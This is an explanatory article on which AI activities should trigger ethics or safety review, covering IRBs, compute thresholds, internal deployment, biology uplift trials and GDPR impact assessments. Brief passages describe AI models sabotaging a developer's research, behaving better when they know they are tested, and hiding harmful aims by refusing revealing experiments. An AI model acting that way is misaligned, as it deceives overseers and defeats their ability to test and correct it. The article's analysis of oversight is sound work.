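# Which AI Activities Should Trigger Ethics or Safety Review

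## What is a review trigger, and what makes one good?

A review trigger is a rule that determines which artificial intelligence (AI) projects must be reviewed, and when. Reviewers examine a planned AI activity and can demand changes, delay it or refuse it. For example, a university might require review of every study that involves volunteers, or a government might require it for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing.

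Review triggers are older than modern AI. In the United States, research on human subjects goes before an institutional review board (IRB) under a federal regulation called the Common Rule. More recently, the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have set requirements for the most advanced AI models, and the companies that build those models have written their own rules. Much AI work still meets no trigger. Most AI research at Stanford University went ahead without IRB review when Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) described, in *ESR*, a wider review they had set up there, the Ethics and Society Review.

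### Scope, criteria and powers

A review trigger determines only which projects get reviewed, not what the reviewers ask or what they may order. Arguments about review often fail to separate these three matters.

In *Pushing the Limits*, Gold and Purves (2026) separate the trigger for review from the questions reviewers consider. Their proposal, which addresses the environmental impact of heavy computing at universities, suggests four yes/no screening questions: whether the project uses specialist hardware such as graphics chips, whether it uses cloud computing for scale or convenience, whether it needs algorithms more demanding than ordinary desktop software, and whether it relies on a service that uses any of these, such as a large language model. One "yes" sends the project to an ethics committee but does not mean the project is unacceptable. The committee then applies seven criteria,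 including whether the researchers need the computing at all and how long they will keep the data.

The two halves can succeed or fail separately. The seven criteria are reasonable things to ask of a large computing project, but the fourth screening question is very broad. A historian who tidies interview transcripts with a chatbot would have to answer "yes". Gold and Purves warn against scoping rules that add unnecessary bureaucracy, but a committee that applied their questions literally would find it hard to avoid this.

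Reviewers' powers vary just as much. The Stanford panel could recommend against a grant, but the funding programme made the final decision. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, can refuse only to publish. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference's ethics advisers received 13 flagged papers in 2020, of which the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition of changes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals now before the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the power to block a release matters because whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether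 its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies that such a requirement would bind.

The more power reviewers have, the better a trigger has to be. If review is only a conversation with a panel, a wrongly flagged project loses an afternoon, but if reviewers can stop the work, it could lose months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes this a design rule, under which burdensome requirements should depend on better measures of risk, while crude measures should trigger only lighter and less final ones.

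### Ethics review and safety review

Ethics review deals with harm to people the work involves or affects, such as volunteers in a study, people whose records are in a dataset, or job applicants a system rejects. Its scope varies. Prunkl and colleagues note that IRBs look mainly at direct effects on research subjects and much less at later applications, whereas the Stanford panel set out to consider harm to society as well.

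Safety review deals with accidents (failures nobody intended), misuse (deliberate harm by someone with access to the system) and loss of control (a system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot readily correct). *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists three bad outcomes from models that a company uses only internally: sabotage of the company's research, direct use of a model for weapons or large cyberattacks, and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. All three can happen in work that involves no research participants.

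A survey of patients about a diagnostic chatbot raises ethical questions but hardly any safety ones, while an experiment that trains a model to break into isolated test computers does the reverse. Some projects need both kinds of review, and the two overlap in practice. The Stanford panel, for example, often raised dual use, meaning the harmful use of research done for good ends. But a condition that works well for sending projects to an ethics committee may be nearly useless for finding those that could cause a catastrophe.

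### The main candidates

Eight conditions are the leading candidates in law, company policy and research practice.

- A study goes to review if it involves living people or identifiable information about them.
- A project goes to review if its data includes personal, sensitive or improperly obtained material.
- A system goes to review if its purpose appears on a legal list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants.
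- A product goes to review if children or people in crisis are likely to use it.
- A model goes to review if the arithmetic operations in its training, known as training compute, exceed a set total.
- A model goes to review if tests show dangerous ability above a set level, for example in biology or hacking.
- An experiment goes to review if it would give a model a harmful ability or tendency, much as some experiments in biology give a microbe a new or stronger property.
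- An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, goes to review if it gains real-world access, such as the means to send email or spend money.

### Five moments

Each of these conditions can apply at one or more of five moments. Reviewers can change almost anything at the earliest moments, when little is known, and can change less later, as more becomes known.

| Moment | What reviewers can know | What they can still change |
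|---|---|---|
| Before an experiment | The plan, the participants, the data | Everything, including whether the work happens |
| Before training | The planned data, computing and security | The data, the scale of the run, protection against theft |
| Before internal use | The trained model's test results | Which staff and computer systems the model can reach |
| Before release | Test results and experience of internal use | The safeguards, the customers, the release itself |
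| After a change in use | How the system has behaved so far | Future use only |

NeurIPS reviews work after it is finished, so a rejection cannot undo an experiment that hurt someone. Bernstein and colleagues placed their review before the release of grant money so that researchers could still change their data, models and collaborators. In their survey, 58% of respondents felt the process had influenced their project's design. This result is self-reported and comes from one university's first year, which covered 41 proposals, but a conference reviewing finished work could hardly have had the same influence.

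An earlier trigger is not always possible, however. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that it makes little sense to impose duties before training on models that have certain abilities, because abilities can appear unexpectedly during training and nobody knows beforehand which models will have them.

Internal use is the trigger point that lawmakers have most easily overlooked. Besides trying a model out, it includes writing code, running experiments, and training or monitoring other models (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, but the company didn't announce the model until 7 April, so a trigger at release would have come six weeks after internal use began. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper,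 2026) traces the gap to product law, where duties begin when goods reach the market. However, under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer is expected to review its safeguards when it decides to release a model or to use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", and the developer does the review itself, so no outsider has the chance to refuse the release or use.

A single check also becomes outdated, because companies can keep adjusting an internal model and connecting it to new systems without issuing a new version. EU rules call for a new assessment of the riskiest general-purpose models when their capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper point out that the company decides which changes count as material.

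### Why triggers use proxies

Nobody can observe the risk of a project that has not happened yet, so rule-makers use a proxy, an easily checked feature that stands in for the risk. Similarly, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, although some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is not. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article about legal rules whose proxies stop working, takes this comparison from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer.

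A trigger that relies on a proxy can be over-inclusive, sending harmless work to review, or under-inclusive, letting risky work through. The article illustrates both errors with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a park that bans vehicles. If the ban is meant to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive because it also keeps out electric cars. If it is meant to prevent loud music, it is under-inclusive because anyone can carry in a speaker. A rule can make both errors at once, and measuring either one requires first stating the rule's purpose.

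Proxies remain in use because the alternative is often worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that imperfect proxies are easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for the companies they cover. Any numerical threshold will also look arbitrary near the cutoff, since a model just under a computing threshold is no safer than one just over it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on an early version of a state policy study in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, respond that governments still set speed limits, even though choosing 65 rather than 66 is arbitrary too.

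### Four tests

Lawyers and policy researchers have proposed several sets of criteria for a good legal definition or threshold. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists six requirements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds when a quantity becomes measurable and whether outsiders can verify it, and Arnold and Bernardo add resistance to circumvention. Most of these criteria reduce to four tests.

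Coverage is the share of all risky projects that the trigger sends to review. Low coverage means missed dangers.

Precision is the share of flagged projects that really are risky. Low precision means wasted reviews. (Schuett uses the same word for clear drafting, which is a different virtue.)

A trigger is easy to check if people can tell with little effort and high confidence whether a project meets its condition. Both the researcher and someone with no stake in the answer must be able to tell. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns of "null compliance" when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, because outsiders cannot know whether a silent company is exempt or in breach.

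Timing is whether people can establish the condition while reviewers can still do something useful about it.

These tests conflict. A direct measure of danger, such as a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen, should have better coverage and precision than a count of computing operations, but it is harder to run and can't be used until there is a model to test. How well a trigger meets these tests also changes as the technology does. Arnold and Bernardo expect any fixed threshold to become over-inclusive, under-inclusive or both, and they consider a procedure for updating it perhaps the most important part of an AI policy.

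### Avoiding a trigger

People change their behaviour when a rule slows their work, and they can avoid a review trigger, so it may cover much less after a year of use than it does on paper.

One way to avoid review is to change a project's description without changing the project. For example, a company might call a working internal tool "research" because research is exempt, or a scientist might split one study into two so that neither is large enough to trigger review. The remedy is a clearer trigger condition and an independent check of the facts.

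The other is to change the work. Sometimes this is what the rule-maker wanted. A team that deletes names and addresses from its data to escape a privacy review has probably made the project safer. At other times the change satisfies the wording but leaves the danger in place. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade its parties to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which did not count as being in orbit. Better inspection could not have closed this gap, because the missiles did not breach the treaty. Closing it required a better proxy, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named such missiles.

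A useful way to judge a proxy is by what a team would have to give up to avoid it. Avoidance does little harm if the team has to drop the dangerous part of the project, but if it only has to change a word on a form, the trigger works only on honest teams.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an organisation runs 1,000 AI projects a year, 10 of them are dangerous, and each review takes 20 hours. Trigger A catches 9 of the dangerous projects but also flags 300 harmless ones. Trigger B catches 5 and flags 5 harmless ones. The organisation could also review all 1,000 projects.

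| | Trigger A | Trigger B | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects caught | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Harmless projects flagged | 300 | 5 | 990 |
| Coverage | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Precision | about 3% | 50% | 1% |
| Hours of review | 6,180 | 200 | 20,000 |

Trigger A has low precision, with about 33 wasted reviews for each useful one, but it catches four more dangerous projects than B for an extra 5,980 hours, or about 1,500 hours each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is. If a missed project does harm equivalent to L hours of reviewers' time, the total burden is 6,180 + L hours under A and 200 + 5L hours under B, so A is better whenever L exceeds 1,495. This assumes that review always prevents the harm. If it does so only half the time, the break-even point doubles to 2,990 hours.

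If an hour costs $100, the first break-even point is about $150,000. If a typical miss is a small privacy breach that costs $50,000 to put right, B is the better choice. If a typical miss could help somebody start an epidemic, A costs very little compared with the harm. The organisation should then seriously consider reviewing everything, even though catching the tenth project would take a further 13,820 hours, or nearly $1.4 million.

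Another option is to follow A with a quick check, since a broad condition with a good check can work better than a single strict condition. Suppose that a one-hour check of everything A flags could clear 250 of the 300 harmless projects and none of the dangerous ones. The organisation would spend 309 hours on checks and 1,180 on full reviews, and each extra dangerous project caught would take about 320 hours instead of 1,500. If the check wrongly cleared one dangerous project, the figure would still be only about 420 hours.

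Real organisations do not know how many dangerous projects their trigger missed, the number that matters most in this calculation, because nobody reviewed those projects. They can count the harmless projects that went to review, and the researchers involved will complain. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged projects would help, but slowly. Under trigger B, a sample of 50 would take 1,000 hours, five times as many as the trigger itself requires, and would have less than a one-in-four chance of finding any of the five dangerous projects it missed.

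## Does the involvement of human participants catch the risks of AI work?

Human participation is the longest-established trigger for research review, and universities already have the committees and forms to apply it. It catches harm to participants fairly well, but it misses most of the dangers of AI, because these fall largely on people who never took part in a study and because much AI work has no participants.

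### What the Common Rule covers

The Common Rule has two main definitions, and a project needs an IRB only if it meets both.

The first defines research as a systematic investigation designed to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that holds beyond the case studied. Testing and evaluation can count, so a study of software can be research. Journalism, biography and oral history do not count, as the University of Portland's *Research* explains to its staff. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for IRBs, says that a hospital's effort to improve its own procedures usually doesn't count either, but may become research if the hospital means to apply the lessons more widely. A company that tests a chatbot only to improve its own product is in much the same position. The same test on the same people can therefore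 be research or not, depending on how the team intends to use the results.

The second definition says that a human subject is "a living individual about whom" an investigator obtains information in either of two ways. In the first, the investigator carries out an intervention (a physical procedure, or a change to the person's surroundings) or an interaction (any communication or contact), and then uses or analyses what this produces. In the second, the investigator obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information without necessarily meeting the person, as in a study of hospital records. Information is private, roughly, if the person could reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, and identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is. The rule does not cover research on records without names or other identifiers, although the Congressional Research Service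 (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that AI and large health datasets have raised new questions about whether the rule still protects people well enough.

The rule also applies only to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022, *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*). The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules, which Marshall University summarises as covering any experiment that involves a "test article", such as a drug or medical device, and at least one human subject. A private company that tests an AI diagnostic device on patients may therefore need IRB review even if it receives no federal money.

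Some research on human subjects is exempt from full review. The exemption that matters most for AI covers "benign behavioral interventions", in which adults agree beforehand to do something harmless and give their answers in speech, in writing or on a recording. The Association for Psychological Science's *Revision to the Common Rule* explains that the activity must be brief and painless, and that the researcher must have no reason to expect it to offend or embarrass anyone. Unless the answers are anonymous or would be harmless if leaked, a board must carry out a limited review. A study that deceives people about its purpose qualifies only if they agree beforehand that they may be misled. Other exemptions cover ordinary teaching methods and some reuse of existing data. Kaushik and colleagues argue that researchers cannot declare their own studies exempt, because a board has to certify the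 exemption.

### Why model training usually falls outside

Suppose a university team trains a model on public web pages and then tests it on chemistry questions. The work is systematic, and if the team means to publish general findings, it is research. But the project has no human subjects, because the team has not interacted with any participants and public web pages are not private information. The MRCT Center gives IRBs a list of seven questions, and this project would be screened out at the second, whether the research involves human participants. Bernstein and colleagues report that boards such as Stanford's treat a study as outside their remit if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour. Training on identifiable medical records could bring the project back under review, but the trigger would be the data.

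Involving human participants in AI work does not bring its wider risks into review. Under the federal rules, an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board reviewing a trial of face-recognition software can ask whether the volunteers agreed to have their pictures taken, but it cannot count later police use of the software as a risk of the research. There is a reasonable case for this limit, since without it a board could block a study because its members disliked how the findings might be used. But the limit also excludes most of the harms that people worry about with AI.

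### The Facebook experiment

Sometimes a study fully meets the definition of human-subjects research and still escapes review. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the News Feeds of 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts from their friends and others fewer gloomy ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. Users who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote slightly fewer positive words, and those who saw fewer gloomy posts wrote slightly fewer negative ones. The largest change was about one word in a thousand. Facebook did not ask users about the experiment and relied on the general terms they had accepted when they joined.

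The researchers had altered people's surroundings, analysed what those people then wrote and published a general conclusion, which meets the Common Rule's definition of research on human subjects. But Facebook was a private company and ran the experiment itself, so it had no duty to have a review board. Cornell University's IRB concluded that its own researcher had seen only the results, never data on individual users, and so had not taken part in human-subjects research that the board would need to review. The journal that published the paper later accepted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but it printed an expression of concern that users had not had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

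If Cornell staff had altered Facebook users' feeds themselves, the university would have had to treat the work as human-subjects research, though the risk to users would have been the same. Today, a company that tests two versions of a chatbot on its customers to see which keeps lonely people talking longer is in the same position as Facebook was.

### Are paid annotators human subjects?

AI researchers also rely on annotators, people they pay to label images, write questions or rate a model's answers, often through online platforms. Between 2015 and 2020, three leading conferences on language processing published 703 papers that used such workers. Only 14 mentioned IRB review or an exemption, according to a count by Shmueli and colleagues that Kaushik and colleagues cite.

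University boards disagree about whether annotators are human subjects. Loyola University's guidance covers almost any study that involves interaction with participants and will be published. Whittier College's guidance suggests that interviews about things, products or policies, rather than about the people interviewed, may not count as human subjects research.

Kaushik and colleagues would use the words "about whom" to decide whether a worker is a human subject. A worker who marks the parts of speech in a sentence is not a subject, because the information is about the sentence. In another study, workers each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analysed how deception varied with age and gender. Those workers were subjects, because the information was about them. The paper also argues that a task should have the same status whether a researcher or a paid worker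 does it. Researchers often label data themselves, and nobody thinks that they are then experimenting on themselves, so paid workers who do the same labelling should not count as subjects either. Otherwise every laboratory assistant who supplied a measurement would be a human subject too.

The main objection is that information about annotators is hard to separate in practice from information that merely comes from them, because annotators can play several roles within one study. Shmueli and colleagues raise this problem and suggest treating all annotation work as human-subjects research. That rule would send a great deal of harmless labelling to review, but it would be far easier to check.

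Neither rule depends on how much the work harms annotators. In one project, researchers paid workers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The information collected was mostly about the chatbot, so on the narrower reading the workers may not have been subjects, even though their job was to draw out offensive language. Kaushik and colleagues argue that employment and workplace-safety rules should protect such workers. This position is consistent, but those rules may do little for someone who takes short tasks from an online platform.

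The definition also leaves a loophole. A team can collect information from and about its annotators, analyse only the part that is not about them, and remove their names. A second study can then use the anonymous data to study the annotators. Review may not be required for either study, though it would be for a single study that did both. Something close to this has happened, with no sign of bad intent. Several teams released question-answering datasets with anonymous worker codes, and Geva and colleagues later used the datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written a given text.

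Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the Common Rule, so that a team would need approval before collecting data it planned to publish if others could use that data to study the workers. A team could still avoid this requirement by keeping its data private and filing two separate plans. To cover that case, they want boards to judge linked studies together. They acknowledge that this is difficult because machine-learning researchers often think of their questions only after they have the data.

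### How boards handle AI studies now

In medicine, IRBs have begun to adapt their procedures to AI. The MRCT Center distinguishes AI that helps to run a study, such as by transcribing interviews, from AI that is the treatment or tool being tested. In the second case, the board asks where the system came from, what its intended use is and whether anyone has analysed its risks. If the study would expose participants to more than minimal risk, meaning more than they encounter in daily life or routine examinations, the full board must review it.

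The University of Washington adopted staged review in August 2025 for medical-school research that recruits the university's patients or uses its medical data. In the discovery stage, researchers explore data and build an algorithm. In the translation stage, they check how well it performs, and in the deployment stage, they use it in a setting where it could affect patients' care. Studies in the first two stages must not influence anyone's treatment and usually get a quicker, expedited review, while deployment studies are more likely to go to the full board. The board reviews one stage at a time, so a project that goes through all three needs at least three submissions. This adds paperwork, but it puts the closest scrutiny on the stage where patients face the most risk.

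The university also changed how it interprets "human subject". Some AI studies of de-identified records now need review because AI may be able to work out whose records they are. The old test of identifiability had become less reliable as the technology improved, and the university changed it without waiting for the federal government to amend its rule.

These reforms do not address harm to people outside the study. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), who also propose a three-stage model, write in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* that AI shifts risk from individual research subjects to the larger populations affected by its decisions. If they are right, a better-run IRB will still look mainly at the research subjects.

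### A trial of chatbots in a biology laboratory

Studies of whether chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon show how much the danger to participants can differ from the danger to everyone else. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without their safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests.

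Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group. The chatbot group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

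Because the trial had participants, it went to a commercial IRB, which approved the plan and later amendments. The participants were adults who gave written consent and could withdraw. They were paid hourly and took laboratory safety training before they started. The researchers chose materials that could not be combined into anything dangerous, including a virus that does not cause disease. These are sensible protections for 153 people in a laboratory. But a trial of chatbots and pottery would also have needed IRB approval, and the board would have asked about consent and safety in the same way.

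Hong and colleagues set up a separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to address the wider danger. The board advised on the design, weighed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the study's funders each had a representative on it. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI companies set up. The researchers deserve credit for creating the board, but the Common Rule does not require one, and a less careful team could have skipped it and still met every requirement of the IRB.

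A study of tasks done only on computers gives a more worrying picture of what chatbots can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of written and programming tasks. On three of the four sets with expert scores, the novices with chatbots beat the experts. Written answers are a weaker sign of danger than laboratory success, and only 57 people took part. Still, the chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them.

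That last finding is a problem for a trigger based on participants, because the test that came closest to measuring the models' full ability needed no participants. The table compares three ways of testing the same chatbot.

| Test | Human subjects? | What an IRB would do |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers virology questions alone | No | Nothing |
| Adults answer the questions for an hour with the chatbot's help | Yes | Perhaps only certify an exemption |
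| Novices use the chatbot in a laboratory for eight weeks | Yes | Review consent, pay and physical safety |

The chatbot is equally dangerous in all three rows. The amount of review rises with the risk to the participants, as the Common Rule intends, and does not reflect the risk from the model. Both studies used models from mid-2025, which are much less capable than those available now, so their estimates of danger are probably too low for current systems.

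### Attaching review to grant money

One response is to keep committee review but trigger it by something other than human participation. Bernstein and colleagues tied Stanford's Ethics and Society Review to grants, because even researchers whose work never reaches an IRB often need funding.

Applicants wrote a statement, usually a page or more, in two parts. The first described the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The second set out principles for reducing those risks and explained how the project's design applied them. The organisers added the second part after early applicants had named risks and then argued that they were unlikely. At least two academics from different fields read each statement and rated their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the hardest cases.

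In the first year the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for further responses on all six large grants and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. In a project to develop AI tutors, the panel worried that a system trained to keep students enrolled would focus on those who were easiest to keep. The researchers promised to consult experts in educational equity and to test the tutors with diverse groups of students.

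The survey of researchers was encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects replied, and all were willing to go through the process again, but 37% of those whose projects had passed without further discussion would do so only if it were compulsory. A voluntary version might therefore lose many of the researchers who did not already care about the subject. In interviews covering 15 projects, only four researchers could point to specific changes they had made, one of whom had rethought the project's main question. Some researchers had applied to the programme because it included the review, so the group was probably more sympathetic to it than researchers in general.

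Researchers who objected were concerned about the panel's power and about duplicate review. Several engineers feared that a panel able to reject projects would start to weigh social good against scientific merit, or would stop people from studying harmful technologies that somebody ought to understand. A medical researcher asked why the panel should have such authority if it would bear no blame when an approved project went wrong. Another researcher could not see how the process differed from an IRB and called the last round of questions "busy work". The two did overlap somewhat, since 14 of the 35 statements discussed matters that belonged to an IRB.

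Funding is easy to check and comes early, but its coverage is limited. The panel saw only the grants of one programme. Bernstein and colleagues defend academic freedom by noting that researchers remain free to find money elsewhere, but so can anyone who wants to avoid review. A company that pays for its own research never meets the trigger. The trigger is also imprecise, since the organisers thought that staff could screen out about half the proposals before any academics read them.

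### Screening for environmental harm

Gold and Purves would keep the existing university committees and add a trigger for review that doesn't depend on human participants. Their four yes/no questions, set out earlier, ask about a project's use of computing. They looked at the 24 large UK research universities in the Russell Group and found 22 research ethics policies. Thirteen mentioned the environment, but the policies typically did not specify how much harm would bring a project into review. Most of the 22 still defined their scope by human participation and human data.

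Researchers can answer Gold and Purves's yes/no questions without guessing what "environmental impact" means, and the questions avoid an arbitrary numerical cutoff. But even a single request to a chatbot counts as a "yes", so a committee would have to separate the projects with trivial impact from those with heavy impact afterwards. Gold and Purves admit that only practice can show whether the thresholds are too strict or too loose, and they have not yet tried them at a university.

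Gold and Purves also see two ways the scheme could fail. Researchers who think a rule is unreasonable may not submit their projects. And under guidance on freedom of speech in England, ethics committees should not impose requirements about the quality of research. A committee that asks whether a project needs so much computing could appear to be imposing one. They reply that ethics and quality are hard to separate, but the uncertainty could make reviewers timid. Even if it worked perfectly, the scheme would address only environmental harm. A small project that taught a model to deceive people would need review because it used specialist chips, but the committee would ask about its carbon emissions, not the deception.

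### Experiments on AI systems for their own sake

The most speculative proposal treats the AI system as something like the participant. A few AI safety researchers have suggested an IRB-like process for experiments that deceive a model, alter its internal workings or put it in distressing situations. The process would not necessarily be compulsory, and other rules would cover ordinary training and commercial use.

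There are two arguments for reviewing experiments on AI systems even when no people take part. First, if some AI systems have interests, experiments could harm them, and researchers should avoid harm that serves no purpose. Second, people may one day want to bargain with a badly behaved model, such as by offering it some benefit in return for admitting its aims. If researchers have routinely used false offers as tests, the model has good reason not to believe a real one.

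Several protections for human participants could carry over to AI models. Researchers could watch for signs of distress and stop an experiment that produced them. They could promise never to lie to a model about bargains, even if they deceived it about other things. They could also let a model refuse a small fixed share of experiments, perhaps 1%, and treat a refusal as a reason to re-examine the experiment.

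Review meant to protect the models themselves faces serious difficulties. Nobody knows how to establish whether a model has interests, so nobody can check whether such review is justified. Giving models a right to refuse experiments could also protect the most dangerous ones, because a model hiding harmful aims would have a strong reason to decline the experiments most likely to reveal them. Many safety tests depend on deception, since a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. IRBs sometimes allow researchers to deceive human participants and explain afterwards, but this is only a partial precedent, because an explanation may mean little to a model whose conversation ends a moment later.

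If models can suffer, everyday use may matter far more to their welfare than experiments do. For now, a laboratory could adopt easier measures without a committee, such as keeping promises to models and recording signs of distress. Compulsory review would slow safety research immediately, and nobody can yet measure its benefit.

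## Should the data a system is trained on trigger review?

A university that trains a language model on public web pages will rarely need IRB review, but in Europe the same project falls under privacy law because the pages contain information about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written examination of the risks and the safeguards against them, before some uses of personal data. Some biosecurity researchers want a comparable trigger for data that could teach a model how to make a virus spread faster.

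### When EU law requires an assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, a page from Malta's regulator, the IDPC, says the organisation has to consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the use. Collecting data, storing it and training a model on it all count as uses.

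*Controller and processor*, the chapter of the GDPR that contains Article 35, names three cases that always require a DPIA:

- automated evaluation of people, done systematically and extensively, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan
- large-scale use of criminal records or of sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnicity
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place, such as a city's camera network.

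Thomas Helbing's *Necessity of a data protection impact assessment*, a lawyer's guide, points out that these cases are not a complete list. It also explains that a doctor or lawyer who works alone does not count as working on a large scale, however sensitive the files.

"Likely to result in a high risk" is vague, so in 2017 the EU's privacy regulators published nine criteria for judging it. As a rule of thumb, a project that meets two of them needs a DPIA. One can be enough, and an organisation whose project meets two can still decide against a DPIA if it records its reasons. The table applies the criteria to a language model trained on scraped web pages, and to a hypothetical town library that trains a small model on borrowing records to predict which members will return books late.

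| Criterion | Language model | Library model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people or predicting their behaviour | Not in training | Yes |
| Automated decisions with serious effects | Not in training | No |
| Systematic monitoring | Arguable | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes, since web pages mention illnesses and beliefs | Arguable |
| Large scale | Yes | No |
| Combining datasets in ways people would not expect | Yes | No |
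| Vulnerable people, including children | Probably | Yes |
| New technology | Yes | Arguable |
| Preventing people from using a right or service | Not in training | No |

The language model clearly meets four criteria and the library's meets two, so both need a DPIA. Almost any large model trained on web text would get the same result as the one in the first column, so the criteria do little to distinguish such models from one another.

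Each country's regulator must publish a list of uses that require a data protection impact assessment, and may publish a list of uses that do not. Germany's list of uses that require one includes customer service run by AI, whether the chatbot belongs to a bank or a furniture shop.

### How organisations carry out DPIAs

The organisation that wants to use the data writes the DPIA itself. It must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, but must consult the regulator only if it concludes that a high risk would remain after its safeguards. A company that rates its risks as low can therefore go ahead without outside scrutiny, so a DPIA often does not amount to review by people who can refuse the work.

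Rating risks as low does not always protect a company from penalties. The football club FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under Article 35, according to Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*. In October 2023, the UK's regulator, which applies a British version of the GDPR, told Snap that it might have failed to properly assess the risks of My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat. Snap redid the assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. The regulator's intervention improved the assessment, but only after Snap had released the chatbot, although the law requires the assessment to be done before release.

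Other organisations tend to carry out DPIAs where the law does not require them, according to La villa numeris' *GDPR*, a position paper that argues for simpler rules. This is to be expected when a missing DPIA can lead to a fine and an unnecessary one takes only staff time. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) blames regulators, saying their interpretations have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". Both sources favour lighter regulation and neither gives figures, so they are weak evidence of how much effort organisations waste. Two enforcement cases also cannot show how often a DPIA changes a project for the better.

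A single data protection impact assessment (DPIA) may cover a set of similar uses with similar risks, so a company that trains ten versions of a model on the same data does not have to write a separate one for each.

### Does a trained model still contain personal data?

Article 35 applies before training because the training data is personal. Whether the GDPR also covers the finished model depends on whether personal data remains in it. Ireland's regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

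A model does not usually hold copies of its training pages. However, the EDPB found that information about people can remain "absorbed" in its weights and that outsiders can sometimes get it out again. It therefore rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous and asked regulators to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

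- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
- someone obtains it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model that the public can download needs to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only employees can reach. Some models fail because of what they are designed to do, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice. A general chatbot that can recount a living politician's career from its training data also seems to fail, so the largest language models will have difficulty qualifying.

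A company benefits greatly if its model is anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to running such a model if doing so involves no other personal data. The EDPB adds that this holds even if the company broke the law when it trained the model. The GDPR does apply to any personal data that the company collects from users later. A business that buys a model has to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, unless the model is anonymous.

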